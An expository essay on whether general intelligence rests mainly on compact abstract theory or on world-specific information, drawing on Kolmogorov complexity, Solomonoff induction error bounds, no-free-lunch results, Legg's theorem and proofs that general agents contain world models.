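# Whether general intelligence consists mainly in abstract theory or in world-specific information

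## The question, and the ideas needed to state it

General intelligence is the ability to learn and to solve problems in many different domains, including domains for which nothing in the learner's makeup prepared it. People learn to walk, haggle, do calculus and design rockets, and no other animal comes close to that range. Researchers in psychology, philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about where the ability comes from. Some locate it in a way of thinking: a mind that reasons well from general principles can enter an unfamiliar domain, look around, and work out most of what it needs. Others locate it in what the mind already contains, an enormous stock of information about the particular world it lives in, much of which it took over from other people. (Psychologists also use "general intelligence" for a statistical factor that explains why people who do well on one mental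 test tend to do well on others. That factor concerns differences between one person and another, whereas the disagreement here is about what makes wide-ranging competence possible at all.)

A participant in an online debate about language models, the AI programs that learn to predict text, condensed the disagreement into two formulas:

- General intelligence = (general learning algorithm) + (data)
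- General intelligence = (learning algorithm) + (general data)

A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns experience into predictions or skills. On what one might call the general-algorithm view, the procedure is the remarkable part, and almost any data is enough to get it started in a new domain. On the general-data view, the procedure can be fairly ordinary, and the mind's range comes from the range of data it learned from. Someone with the general-algorithm view sees the Moon landing as the work of a species that evolved on the African savanna and solved a problem about as far outside its original domain as possible. Someone with the general-data view will point out that the American space program relied heavily on engineers who had already built rockets in wartime Germany. People who hold the general-data view usually cite The Secret of Our Success, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's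 book on inherited culture.

The commenter called this framing fuzzy and did not fully endorse it, and it does leave something out. Neither formula has a quantity in it. A believer in the general algorithm may still think that the algorithm needs decades of data, and a believer in general data may think that a few hundred compact principles would capture most of what is useful in it. So the question needs a sharper form. How much of what a successful agent knows could compact, general rules supply, and how much is information about its particular world that it has to get from outside? (An agent, here, is anything that acts to reach goals: a person, an animal, a program.)

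The answer matters for AI risk because forecasts about powerful AI rely on it, often implicitly. It bears on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It also bears on what a very capable system could do in a setting it has barely observed, and how much people could limit such a system by limiting its information.

### Bits, hypotheses, priors and models

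World-specific information is true of the particular world an agent acts in, and the agent could not work it out by reasoning alone. The combination of a neighbor's safe is an example, because an agent can learn it only through some contact with the neighbor, the safe or something connected to them. The millionth digit of pi does not qualify, since anyone with enough patience can calculate it.

Information is measured in bits. An agent gains one bit by halving the number of equally likely possibilities. Finding one marked card among eight takes three halvings, from eight to four to two to one, so learning the card's position gives the agent 3 bits. In general, picking out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits. When the possibilities are not equally likely, learning that something of probability p is true gives log₂(1/p) bits, so unlikely truths carry more information than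 likely ones.

A hypothesis is a claim about the world that makes some observations more probable than others, such as "the third stair creaks." "Unsupported objects fall" is an abstract hypothesis, meaning a compact rule that holds across many situations and so predicts many particular facts. Mathematicians measure compactness precisely by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object.

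An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it sees the data. Every learner needs one. Suppose that a machine prints 2, 4, 6. The rule "double the position" predicts 8 next. The rule "double the position n, then add (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)" also fits these numbers but predicts 14. Multiplying the added term by any constant gives another rule that fits. An agent that confidently expects 8 does so because its prior favored the first rule. *Minimally Naturalistic Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an article on how to build general AI, argues that learning without any bias is impossible because data can be extended in infinitely many ways. It bases this on a broad reading of the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a mathematical result about learning. The article concludes that builders must match their agents' abilities and environments to those of humans. But the need for some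 bias does not settle how much is needed, or whether a preference for simple rules would be enough. The universal prior, which covers all computable hypotheses and gives shorter programs more weight, expresses that preference mathematically.

An agent with a good prior can still fail to find the right hypothesis. *Learning Issues*, a section of a textbook on AI, describes learning as a search through possible models for those that best fit the data, given a bias. The space of models is nearly always too large to search systematically, so almost all practical methods search locally, for instance by making small changes to a current guess. A learner can therefore fail because its prior gives the truth almost no probability, or because its search never reaches the truth. More thinking can help with a failed search but does much less for a bad prior. Overcoming a bad prior takes more data, and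 no amount of data will raise the probability of a hypothesis that the agent started at zero.

An agent's world model is whatever it uses to predict how its actions will change its environment. A cook's world model includes the fact that heat thickens custard and the fact that the left burner on her stove runs hot. World models usually mix theory and world-specific information in this way, which is one reason people find it hard to say how much of their competence is theory.

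Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, which is performance that comes from stored knowledge, from fluid intelligence, which is performance added by thinking a problem through. Someone who answers "56" on hearing "seven times eight" relies on crystallized intelligence. Someone who has to work out 73 times 48 relies largely on fluid intelligence, but also on memorized multiplication tables for most of the steps. This distinction is separate from the one between world-specific and abstract knowledge. A physicist's memory of Newton's laws is crystallized but very abstract, while a detective who reasons from a muddy boot to a suspect is using fluid intelligence on particular facts.

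### A thousand locks

For example, suppose a lock has 1,024 possible codes, numbered 0 to 1,023, and an agent has no reason to think any code is more likely than another. Halving the number of possible codes ten times leaves one, so the agent is missing 10 bits of information.

Now the agent learns the rule that every code is a square number. The squares in range run from 0 × 0 = 0 to 31 × 31 = 961, which leaves 32 possible codes. Halving 32 five times leaves one, so the agent is missing 5 bits. Trying codes one at a time would take about 512 attempts on average without the rule, and 16 or 17 with it.

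Now suppose the town has 1,000 such locks, and each owner picked a square independently. Without the rule, the agent is missing 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 bits. Learning the rule once removes 5 bits per lock, or 5,000 in all. Reasoning can't reduce the remaining 5,000, because one lock's code gives no information about which square another owner chose. The agent has to get them by observing each lock.

The square rule is itself information about this world. In the next town, every code might be a multiple of 32. That rule is just as compact and also leaves 32 codes, so it saves the same 5 bits per lock. An agent can work out both lists by pure reasoning, but it can't learn that way which list applies in which town. If it used the square rule in the next town, it would be worse off than an agent with no rule, since only four of the 32 codes in use there (0, 64, 256 and 576) are squares. Abstract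 theory and world-specific information therefore overlap, because a true abstract hypothesis about the world is world-specific information that covers many cases.

The example also shows that the rule is useful because the agent can reuse it. Suppose the agent's prior gave the square rule a probability of 1 in 32,768 and otherwise expected no pattern. Learning that the rule is true then takes 15 bits of information. The rule saves 5 bits per lock, so it saves less than that on one lock, exactly that on three, and 5,000 bits on 1,000 locks. The agent could also discover the rule for itself, by the same arithmetic. Any particular square has a probability of 1 in 32 if the rule holds and 1 in 1,024 if there is no pattern, so each lock that opens on a square multiplies the odds in favor of the rule by 32. After three locks the odds are about even. After six they are roughly 33,000 to 1, and the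 agent can apply the rule to the other 994.

The even split between rule and remainder results from the numbers chosen for the example. A rule that left only two codes per lock would remove 9,000 of the 10,000 bits, and one that left 512 would remove 1,000. How the real world divides is an empirical question, and much of the dispute is about it. Some bits are also more useful than others. A burglar who cares about one particular safe needs only the 5 bits that belong to it and can ignore the other 4,995, so a large remainder need not be a problem for an agent with narrow goals.

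### Having information and being able to acquire it

Suppose the town of locks has two agents. One has a notebook with all 1,000 codes but has never noticed that they are squares. The other has no notebook, but it knows that the codes are squares and is good at finding things out. Today the agent with the notebook opens every door on the first try. If the owners pick new squares overnight, the notebook becomes worthless, and the other agent is no worse off.

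*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, advises readers judging how general a mind is, "don't ask how much something knows. Ask how much it learns." Its example is two people who have each moved to a new town. Alice memorizes the routes she needs turn by turn, such as the way from her house to the hardware store. We can suppose that the other person learns how the streets connect. On an ordinary day they may reach the store equally fast, but the second person will find another route more easily when roadworks close Third Street. This is a sensible test of generality but a poor guide to what an agent can do right now, because an agent that could learn the code to a lock can't open it until it has learned the code.

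How long this period lasts depends partly on limits that apply to every learner. The answer to a yes-or-no question yields at most 1 bit on average, so an agent that learns only through such questions needs about 5,000 of them to recover the 5,000 bits that the square rule leaves open. Most actions yield far less. For example, trying one of 32 possible codes and failing yields only about 0.05 bits. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay aimed partly at people who imagine superintelligences drawing impossible inferences from almost no input, argues that there are probably mathematical limits on how fast anything can learn, and that a system has to build each inference on earlier ones. The point about input is secure because it follows from counting. The claim about sequential inference is less secure, at least as a guide to practice, because it doesn't specify how long the steps take,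 and a fast enough machine might complete a great many before anyone noticed.

The distinction is not clean, because some of what looks like a talent for acquiring information may be information that the agent already has. People tend to treat sample efficiency, which is how much an agent learns from a given amount of data, as a property of the learning procedure, but it also depends on the agent's prior. The agent described earlier gave the square rule a prior probability of 1 in 32,768 and reached even odds after three locks. A second agent with the same procedure but a prior of 1 in 2⁵⁰ would need ten locks to reach even odds. An onlooker would call the first agent the better learner, but the only difference is that it started with more information about the town, whether by luck, by inheritance or because someone put it there.

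### Three questions under one heading

People who argue over whether intelligence is mostly theory or mostly information are often answering different questions.

What counts as intelligence is partly a question about words. We can reserve the term for the ability to learn, or apply it to whatever produces success. Under the first definition, the notebook's owner can open every door but is not intelligent. *Defining Intelligence*, a review of published definitions in psychology and computer science, finds inconsistencies and proposes that the two fields agree on a common vocabulary in which "intelligence", "achievement" and "expertise" are separate terms. This would prevent some pointless disputes, but we would still need to find out how much expertise a given task demands.

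What success actually depends on is an empirical question, and the answer can differ from task to task. It can't always be given in percentages. When theory and information work together, asking for the share of each is a little like asking whether a rectangle's area comes more from its length or its width.

The question of which of the two an agent would gain more from increasing does have an answer, but it depends on how much of each the agent already has. If the rectangle is 10 meters long and 2 meters wide, an extra meter of width adds 10 square meters and an extra meter of length adds 2. Similarly, an agent that has recorded 900 codes without spotting the pattern can need 500 fewer bits for the last 100 locks just by thinking about its notes, with no new observation. An agent that knows the rule but has seen no codes has nothing further to gain from theorizing about these locks and should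 look at some.

These questions are easy to confuse. If experienced workers beat clever beginners at some job, it doesn't follow that intelligence is knowledge, or that another year of experience would help the experienced workers more than a new idea would. Similarly, defining intelligence as the ability to learn doesn't show that an AI system with more of that ability could manage without the facts.

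## What the mathematics of prediction says about starting ignorant

In the town of locks, the agent that began with less information needed more observations to catch up. Algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures information by the length of computer programs, has general versions of this result. It sets limits on how well a predictor can do, given what it starts with, in any world that a program could simulate.

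### Measuring information by program length

Take a universal computer U, meaning one that can imitate any other computer when it receives a suitable interpreter. With U fixed, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x has a formula, in which U(p) = x means that program p makes U print x and stop:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A million ones and the first million digits of pi both have low complexity, because a short program can print either. A record of a million fair coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because short programs are scarce. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ programs that are at least k bits shorter, so at most a fraction 2¹⁻ᵏ of the strings can have such a program. At most about two strings in a million, for example, have a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

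No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x. The length of any program that prints x is an upper limit on K(x). But proving that this length is the minimum requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can determine which of those will ever stop.

The complexity of x also depends on what the computer can already read. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as an extra input. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with the text of *Hamlet*. A computer with no other resources needs the whole play, perhaps in compressed form. A computer with an internet connection needs only a one-line download command, and someone who has memorized the play needs only its title.

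### Solomonoff induction and its error bounds

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used program length to define a predictor for any subject. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) explains how it works. The predictor considers every computable hypothesis, meaning every program that gives a probability for each possible next symbol. It starts with weights called the universal prior, in which a hypothesis of complexity K gets a weight of 2⁻ᴷ. A 10-bit hypothesis therefore gets 1/1,024, and a 30-bit one gets about a billionth. To predict the next symbol, the predictor takes the weighted average of all the hypotheses' probabilities. After each symbol arrives, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the symbol, then rescales the weights.

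Suppose that the world produces a definite sequence of bits, and that the true hypothesis has complexity K. The probability that the weighted average gives to the whole sequence so far starts at 1, and each new bit multiplies it by the probability that the average gave to that bit. It never falls below 2⁻ᴷ, because the true hypothesis contributes that much on its own. If the predictor always bets on the likelier bit, it is wrong only when the actual bit had a probability of one half or less, so each mistake at least halves the probability of the whole sequence. That probability can halve at most K times without falling below 2⁻ᴷ, so the predictor makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence continues.

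*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis on idealized learning agents, gives a slightly looser limit of about 1.4 times the length of any program that generates the sequence. This limits how many mistakes the predictor makes, but not when it makes them. For example, a program that prints a billion zeros and then switches to ones can be very short, but the predictor will get the switch wrong after a billion correct predictions.

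When outcomes are partly random, even someone who knows the true probabilities will get many of them wrong, so the useful measure is the gap between the predicted and true probabilities. Hutter shows that if this gap is squared for each possible next symbol and the squares are summed over all symbols and all time, the expected total is at most K ln 2, or about 0.69K, where K is now the complexity of the true probability rule. If K is 1,000 bits, the expected total is at most 693. Being off by 0.1 about the next bit adds 0.02 (0.01 for each of the two outcomes), so on average the predictor will be that far off at most about 35,000 times, however long it runs. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* compares the method with an informed predictor that knows the true probabilities from the start. The informed predictor makes fewer mistakes, but the difference grows only as the square root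 of the number of mistakes the informed predictor makes.

A cleverer method could not do much better than K mistakes in most worlds, by a counting argument that Hutter mentions. Across all the worlds that output n arbitrary bits and then zeros forever, any guess about one of the first n bits is right in exactly half, so every predictor averages n/2 mistakes on those bits. Nearly all of these worlds have a complexity of about n. Better reasoning doesn't help, because the earlier bits contain no information about the later ones.

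### What built-in knowledge is worth

If the predictor starts with a file of knowledge that its hypotheses can use, the same halving argument applies, with K(world | file) in place of K(world).

For example, suppose that a world has laws that take 1,000 bits to state and also 1,000,000 bits of brute facts, such as where the islands are and which berries are poisonous. The facts don't follow from the laws or from one another. Ignoring small constants, the limits are:

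| Built in before the start | Most mistakes possible |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,001,000 |
| The laws | 1,000,000 |
| Half of the facts | 501,000 |
| All of the facts, but not the laws | 1,000 |
| The laws and all of the facts | About 0 |

These are worst cases. If the facts resemble coin flips, the predictor will guess half of them correctly by luck.

By this count, knowing the laws from the start gives only a small advantage, saving at most 1,000 mistakes. The count assumes the universal prior, which includes the right laws among its hypotheses and gives them some weight, so a predictor using it can learn them with few mistakes. A predictor that cannot represent the laws could keep making mistakes wherever they apply, without limit.

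An agent missing a million bits of information about the world may not need a million observations to learn them. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives an example in which the first observation has a complexity of 3 × 2²¹ bits, or about 6.3 million, and contains all the information about the world. The standard bound allows millions of mistakes. But after that observation, the remaining complexity of the world given what the predictor has seen is about zero, and it makes only a handful of mistakes. Two agents facing the same K can therefore need very different amounts of time to learn if one receives only yes-or-no answers and the other has a good camera.

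Ebtekar and colleagues prove a more general result about rivals. They score predictors by total surprise: whenever a symbol arrives to which the predictor gave probability p, its loss grows by log₂(1/p) bits. Let q stand for everything that a predictor can consult, including its stored files and whatever it can download. They call this its information vantage point. Up to a constant, the theorem is:

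loss of Solomonoff induction with access to q − loss of a rival ≤ information about the data that the rival's code contains and q lacks

A rival can therefore win by a wide margin only if it already contained some information about the data. A companion theorem shows that ingenuity can't produce such a rival. On average, a program that starts from q can't generate more information about the data than its own length, even if it uses random numbers. An engineer can give a machine all the information she has, but clever design won't add more.

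These theorems assume unlimited computing power, so information counts as missing only if an agent couldn't compute it from what it already knows. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that much of today's AI software follows in principle from what people knew in 1960. With infinite computation, they suggest, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models. But no amount of computation in 1960 would have yielded later political trends or the readings of telescopes that nobody had built. What is built into a real agent may therefore be world-specific information or the saved results of computation. Saved results greatly help an agent with limited computing power, but they don't lower these bounds.

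### What the invariance theorem hides

All of these numbers depend on the choice of the computer U. The standard reassurance is the invariance theorem. For any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter for V that runs on U. Putting it in front of any program for V gives a program for U that is longer by the interpreter's fixed length. The same argument works with U and V swapped.

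The theorem puts no limit on the size of c. Let V be the same machine as U, but with an encyclopedia in its permanent memory that any program can read. V is still a universal computer and the theorem still holds, with c about as large as the compressed encyclopedia. But K_V(x) is now roughly K_U(x | encyclopedia). A Solomonoff predictor on V supposedly starts from nothing, yet it makes the same predictions as one on U that has the encyclopedia, so choosing the reference machine amounts to choosing what knowledge to build in.

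Hutter considers only constants of reasonable size, and suggests that 100 is reasonable, 2³⁰ may be, and 2⁵⁰⁰ is not. But 2³⁰ bits is about 134 megabytes. In 2016, as Leike describes, the Hutter Prize for text compression used a 100-megabyte excerpt from the English Wikipedia, and the whole excerpt would fit inside that constant uncompressed.

The theorem is reassuring in the long run. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, a critical survey of the subject, explains that if we fix two machines and then let a sequence grow, the complexities per symbol on the two machines converge. If we fix the sequence first and choose the machines afterwards, the complexities can differ by any amount. An agent with a finite life has a finite amount of data, so the long run may never arrive. Leike draws a similar conclusion: the constant can be large enough to prevent any finite-time guarantee that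 holds for all machines. (Intelligence tests based on the universal prior have the same dependence.)

A natural choice of machine would help. Leike describes Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to accept only machines with a short interpreter on some trusted machine, but then the choice of trusted machine needs a justification. In practice, people would notice an encyclopedia in the hardware and sensibly object, but their objection relies on a prior judgment about what counts as knowledge.

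Sterkenburg goes further and doubts that Solomonoff induction can serve as a gold standard for machine learning. For any computable predictor, there is some universal machine on which it counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore rules out no computable predictor until someone picks a machine, and picking a machine amounts to picking a bias. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this dependence and make use of it. They ask only that a predictor do nearly as well as any method it can reach from its own starting point, which need not be neutral.

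### Legg's theorem: powerful predictors are complex

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so no machine can run it exactly. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can match it on every sequence, and Sterkenburg presents a short version of the argument. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by repeatedly running the predictor and writing down whichever bit it assigns the lower probability. A program can generate this sequence, but the predictor will never learn to predict it.

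Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, turned Putnam's argument into a theorem about how complex a predictor must be. Legg gives predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes on it. Legg proves that any computable predictor able to learn every computable sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n minus a constant that doesn't depend on n.

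To see why, let p be such a predictor, and let ω be the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what p predicts. A program for ω needs only a copy of p and some fixed code, c bits long, that runs p and flips its answers, so K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c. Since p is wrong about every bit of ω, it never learns ω. But p learns every sequence of complexity n or less, so K(ω) > n. Therefore K(p) > n − c.

Legg's conclusion that very powerful predictors must be complex does not prove the general-data view, because of what the n bits are for. Legg also constructs a predictor of about the minimum size, which runs all programs of length n or less in parallel and follows one whose output matches the data. Some programs print for a while and then never print again, and the predictor must not wait for them. Legg therefore builds in a single number h, the number of programs that print forever. Once h programs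 have printed far enough, the predictor can ignore the rest. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs to count, so writing down h takes about n bits, which make up nearly all of the predictor's complexity.

The value of h is a mathematical fact that holds in every possible world, so it is not world-specific information. An agent couldn't learn it by exploring islands and tasting berries. It differs from the millionth digit of pi only in that no general procedure can calculate numbers like h.

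Legg's definition of learning leaves out most world-specific information. Suppose a sequence starts with an encyclopedia, written in bits, and continues with zeros forever. A predictor that always predicts 0 learns this sequence by Legg's standard, because its mistakes eventually end, even though it gets a large share of the encyclopedia wrong. Legg uses a sequence of this kind to show that a trivial predictor can learn sequences far more complex than itself.

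The sequences that require a complex predictor are also extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that a single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program generates the first n bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large. That covers anything we could hope to simulate. The short predictor is itself far too slow to use, since after 100 bits it has to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, a total of more than 10⁶⁰ steps.

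The theorem has more force when predictors have to be fast. Legg notes that the result carries over to measures of complexity that include running time, because flipping a prediction takes almost no time. A short, fast predictor therefore always fails on some sequence generated by a program that is nearly as short and fast. But that sequence has to be built to defeat that particular predictor. A sailor has no reason to expect this from the weather, though a poker player might face something similar against an opponent with an exact copy of her strategy.

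### No free lunch, and the replies

Solomonoff's predictor can learn because it favors short programs, and the no-free-lunch theorem shows that a learner that favors no rule over another can't learn. Ebtekar and colleagues give a version that follows from counting. Suppose an unknown rule assigns one of k labels to each of n objects, and a learner has seen the labels of m of them. Exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ possible rules agree with those labels. For any unseen object and any label, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those rules give the object that label. With ten objects, two labels and seven objects seen, eight rules remain. Four of them label the eighth object "yes" and four label it "no", whatever the first seven labels were.

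*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states the best-known form of the no free lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996. Every learner averages 50 percent accuracy on examples it hasn't seen, across all yes-or-no labeling problems, weighted equally. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David give a version without averaging, in which every learner has some task on which it will probably do badly while another learner does perfectly.

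Experience with earlier problems doesn't remove the need for a starting bias, because learning which bias works is another learning problem. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a model of evolution. In an infinite population of creatures, each follows a fixed rule that assigns one of 19 possible responses to each of 19 possible inputs. Each day brings a new input, and only the creatures that respond correctly survive. After three days, all the survivors have responded correctly to three inputs. But if the original population contained every possible rule equally often, only 1 in 19 of them will survive the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Natural selection can produce creatures that generalize only if the starting population was already uneven in a helpful way, for example because simple mechanisms arise more often than complicated ones.

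Goldblum and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it has much to do with real problems. Giving every possible dataset equal weight puts nearly all of the weight on datasets with no pattern, since so few strings have short programs. Real datasets do have patterns. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels in various collections of images and tables, and for most collections the compressed labels and the network together were far smaller than a direct listing of the labels. They also turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, and networks designed for computer vision predicted well after training on them, although the original data weren't visual. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that took longer formulas to generate. Even untrained versions of GPT-2, with random settings, favored simple sequences.

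This is good evidence that one modest bias is useful across many subjects. The bias also takes few bits to specify. Goldblum and colleagues mention a computer-vision model that was close to the best of its time and whose code fits in 280 characters, or about 2,200 bits. They also calculate what happens when 20,000 test examples are used to choose among 100 million candidate models, a choice that takes only 27 bits to specify. With 99 percent probability, the chosen model's error rate on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test. But a short description of the learner doesn't limit how much it has to learn. A dataset that compresses to a tenth of its size has plenty of structure, and the remaining tenth can still be billions of bits.

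Later work has refined and challenged the reply. According to *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025), the standard theorem relies on all inputs being equally common, and no longer applies if we know that they have a low Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The paper also proves a replacement theorem for uneven inputs, so the limit changes but doesn't disappear.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that machine learning works partly because of how people classify things, collect data about them and assemble the datasets, and that "the world is simple" does little to explain its success. If that is right, some of the structure that learners exploit comes from people who already knew a good deal about the subject.

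Ebtekar and colleagues ask what the simplicity of the data is measured relative to, which is the problem of the reference machine again. They add that a bias's success on past datasets supports using it on future ones only if we already trust some form of induction. This is a fair point about ultimate justification, but it applies equally to every belief about the future, including that the sun will rise, so it gives no special reason to expect a preference for simplicity to stop working.

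### Laws, facts and addresses

The theorems settle part of the dispute. An agent cannot work out by reasoning a fact that is independent of everything it has, so if it lacks a million such bits, it has to get them from outside. The theorems also show that a general learner can be small. They do not establish how the complexity of the actual world divides between laws and brute facts. The figures of 1,000 and 1,000,000 bits in the example are arbitrary, and the mathematics would work just as well with the two reversed.

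A complete and very short description of the universe wouldn't settle the question either. Ebtekar and colleagues cite Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. A short program can print the entire library, but directions to any one book are generally as long as the book, so the program is useless as a source of information. In our universe, the directions might be shorter. If a short program without any randomness generated exactly 10²⁴ planets, specifying an agent's planet would take only 80 bits, and every fact about its islands and berries would follow. But the agent could exploit this only by simulating the universe in enough detail to recognize its own planet. An agent with a realistic computer would still have to learn those facts by observation. And if the laws involve real chance, each random outcome adds information that even a perfect simulation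 would lack.

Prediction bounds also treat all missing bits of information as equally important, but an agent with narrow goals, like the burglar who cares about one safe, may need only a few of those bits.

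## What an agent must know about its world to reach many goals

How much an agent has to know depends on its goals. A locksmith who must open any door a customer names needs far more information about the town than a burglar who wants to open one safe.

Some researchers have doubted that even a versatile agent must store much about its world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so that a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without an internal description of its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, at least implicitly. Someone who knew only which action the agent would choose for each goal could work out how its world responds to its actions. (A well-known theorem from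 1970 already held that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But Richens and colleagues point out that its standard for a model is so weak that a machine that always does the same thing can meet it.)

### Worlds, goals and failure rates

The theorem concerns a world with finitely many states, in which the agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state. For each state, action and next state, there is a fixed probability P that the action leads from the first state to the second. A complete table of these probabilities would be enough to simulate the world, and Richens and colleagues count any table with limited errors as a world model. Other researchers use the term more loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026), it can mean anything from a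 video generator to a program that predicts observations and actions together.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or at any time in the future. Composite goals chain these subgoals in a fixed order and may let the agent choose between chains. For example, a maintenance robot might need to either repair a machine through a set series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on how likely each step is to work. The depth n of a composite goal is the number of subgoals in its longest chain.

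Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows a failure rate, δ (delta), relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would reach a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.25 must reach it with probability at least 0.6. The agent must meet this standard for every composite goal up to depth n. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works or how it learned, except that it doesn't choose at random.

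### Reading probabilities from choices

Suppose that pulling a lever opens a hatch with probability P, and that the hatch closes again before the next pull. The agent can succeed in either of two ways:

- Press a red button, then pull the lever ten times, with the hatch opening at most k times.
- Press a blue button, then pull the lever ten times, with the hatch opening more than k times.

The agent can't influence how often the hatch opens in ten pulls, so only its choice of button matters. A perfect agent will press the button that matches the more likely result.

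If P is 0.3, the hatch opens at most twice with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65. A perfect agent therefore presses blue when k is 0, 1 or 2, and red when k is 3 or more. An observer who sees it switch at 3 out of 10 can conclude that P is near 0.3. An imperfect agent with δ = 0.4 might switch at k = 2 instead, because pressing red there would give it 62 percent of the best possible chance of success. Pressing red at k = 1 would give it only 18 percent, which is too low for an agent with δ = 0.4.

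The same procedure works for every transition in the world. Each pull adds two subgoals (being at the lever and pulling it, then getting the specified result) and the button adds one, so a goal with ten pulls has a depth of 21. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ obtained in this way satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with P = 0.5, the formula gives these limits:

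| Depth n | Number of pulls | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 101 | 50 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 10,001 | 5,000 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

In the last row, the agent needs to do only 1 percent as well as the best possible agent, but it must still contain a fairly accurate model. In 5,000 pulls, the hatch will almost always open between 2,400 and 2,600 times. An agent that bet on a number far outside this range would succeed so rarely that its chance of success would be less than 1 percent of the best possible chance.

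Rare events are an exception. For P = 0.001, a perfect record at depth 101 only limits the error to about 0.0045, more than four times P. An agent could treat a one-in-a-thousand event as impossible and still do very well at goals of this depth.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked well when their average failure rate was low.

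Increasing the goal depth from 50 to 600 reduced the two errors only slightly, to 0.155 and 0.031. The limiting factor was the agents' experience, because the procedure could not extract information they had never collected. These agents also planned with an explicit model from the start, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent's choices, but it is not evidence that an agent built without a model would develop one.

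### Short sight, chance and hidden states

The theorem gives no useful limit at depth 1, where an agent cares only about the very next state. Suppose that one lever opens the hatch with a probability of 0.9 and another with a probability of 0.2. The agent only has to know which lever is better, and Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the value of any individual probability. But it does need the ranking, which is less precise than the probabilities but is also world-specific information.

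*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate δ is below one half. An agent that flipped a coin to decide between the red and blue buttons would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, whatever the value of P, so it could reach δ = 0.5 while knowing nothing. The bounds are also somewhat looser. For P = 0.5, n = 101 and no failures, the bound is about 0.11 instead of 0.07.

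Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomize. Each goal can offer a choice between just two sequences, such as one opening of the hatch or s failures in a row. If P = 0.3, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.34 and four have 0.24, so a perfect agent will prefer the failures when s is 3 and the opening when s is 4. These two choices alone place P between about 0.28 and 0.32. As n grows, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the original bound.

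The extension to worlds that the agent can't fully observe is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no deadline, so after the first action the agent can act at random until it happens to do what the goal requires, though it may never find out that it succeeded. Only the first action requires knowledge, because to choose it the agent must judge which of two sequences of hidden events is more likely.

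This works because the goals are about the true states of the world. If they were only about what the agent observes, and every state looked the same to it, its actions would not affect its success, and it would not need to know P. Similarly, a doctor who wants patients to recover needs to know more about the disease than one who only wants them to stop reporting symptoms.

### The agent that arrives ignorant

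The agent in the main theorem pursues many goals in a single world, and it must be competent from the first state, before it has seen the result of any action. A fast learner new to that world would fail this test at first but might pass it after gaining experience. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the general-algorithm view, which is about what a newcomer can learn.

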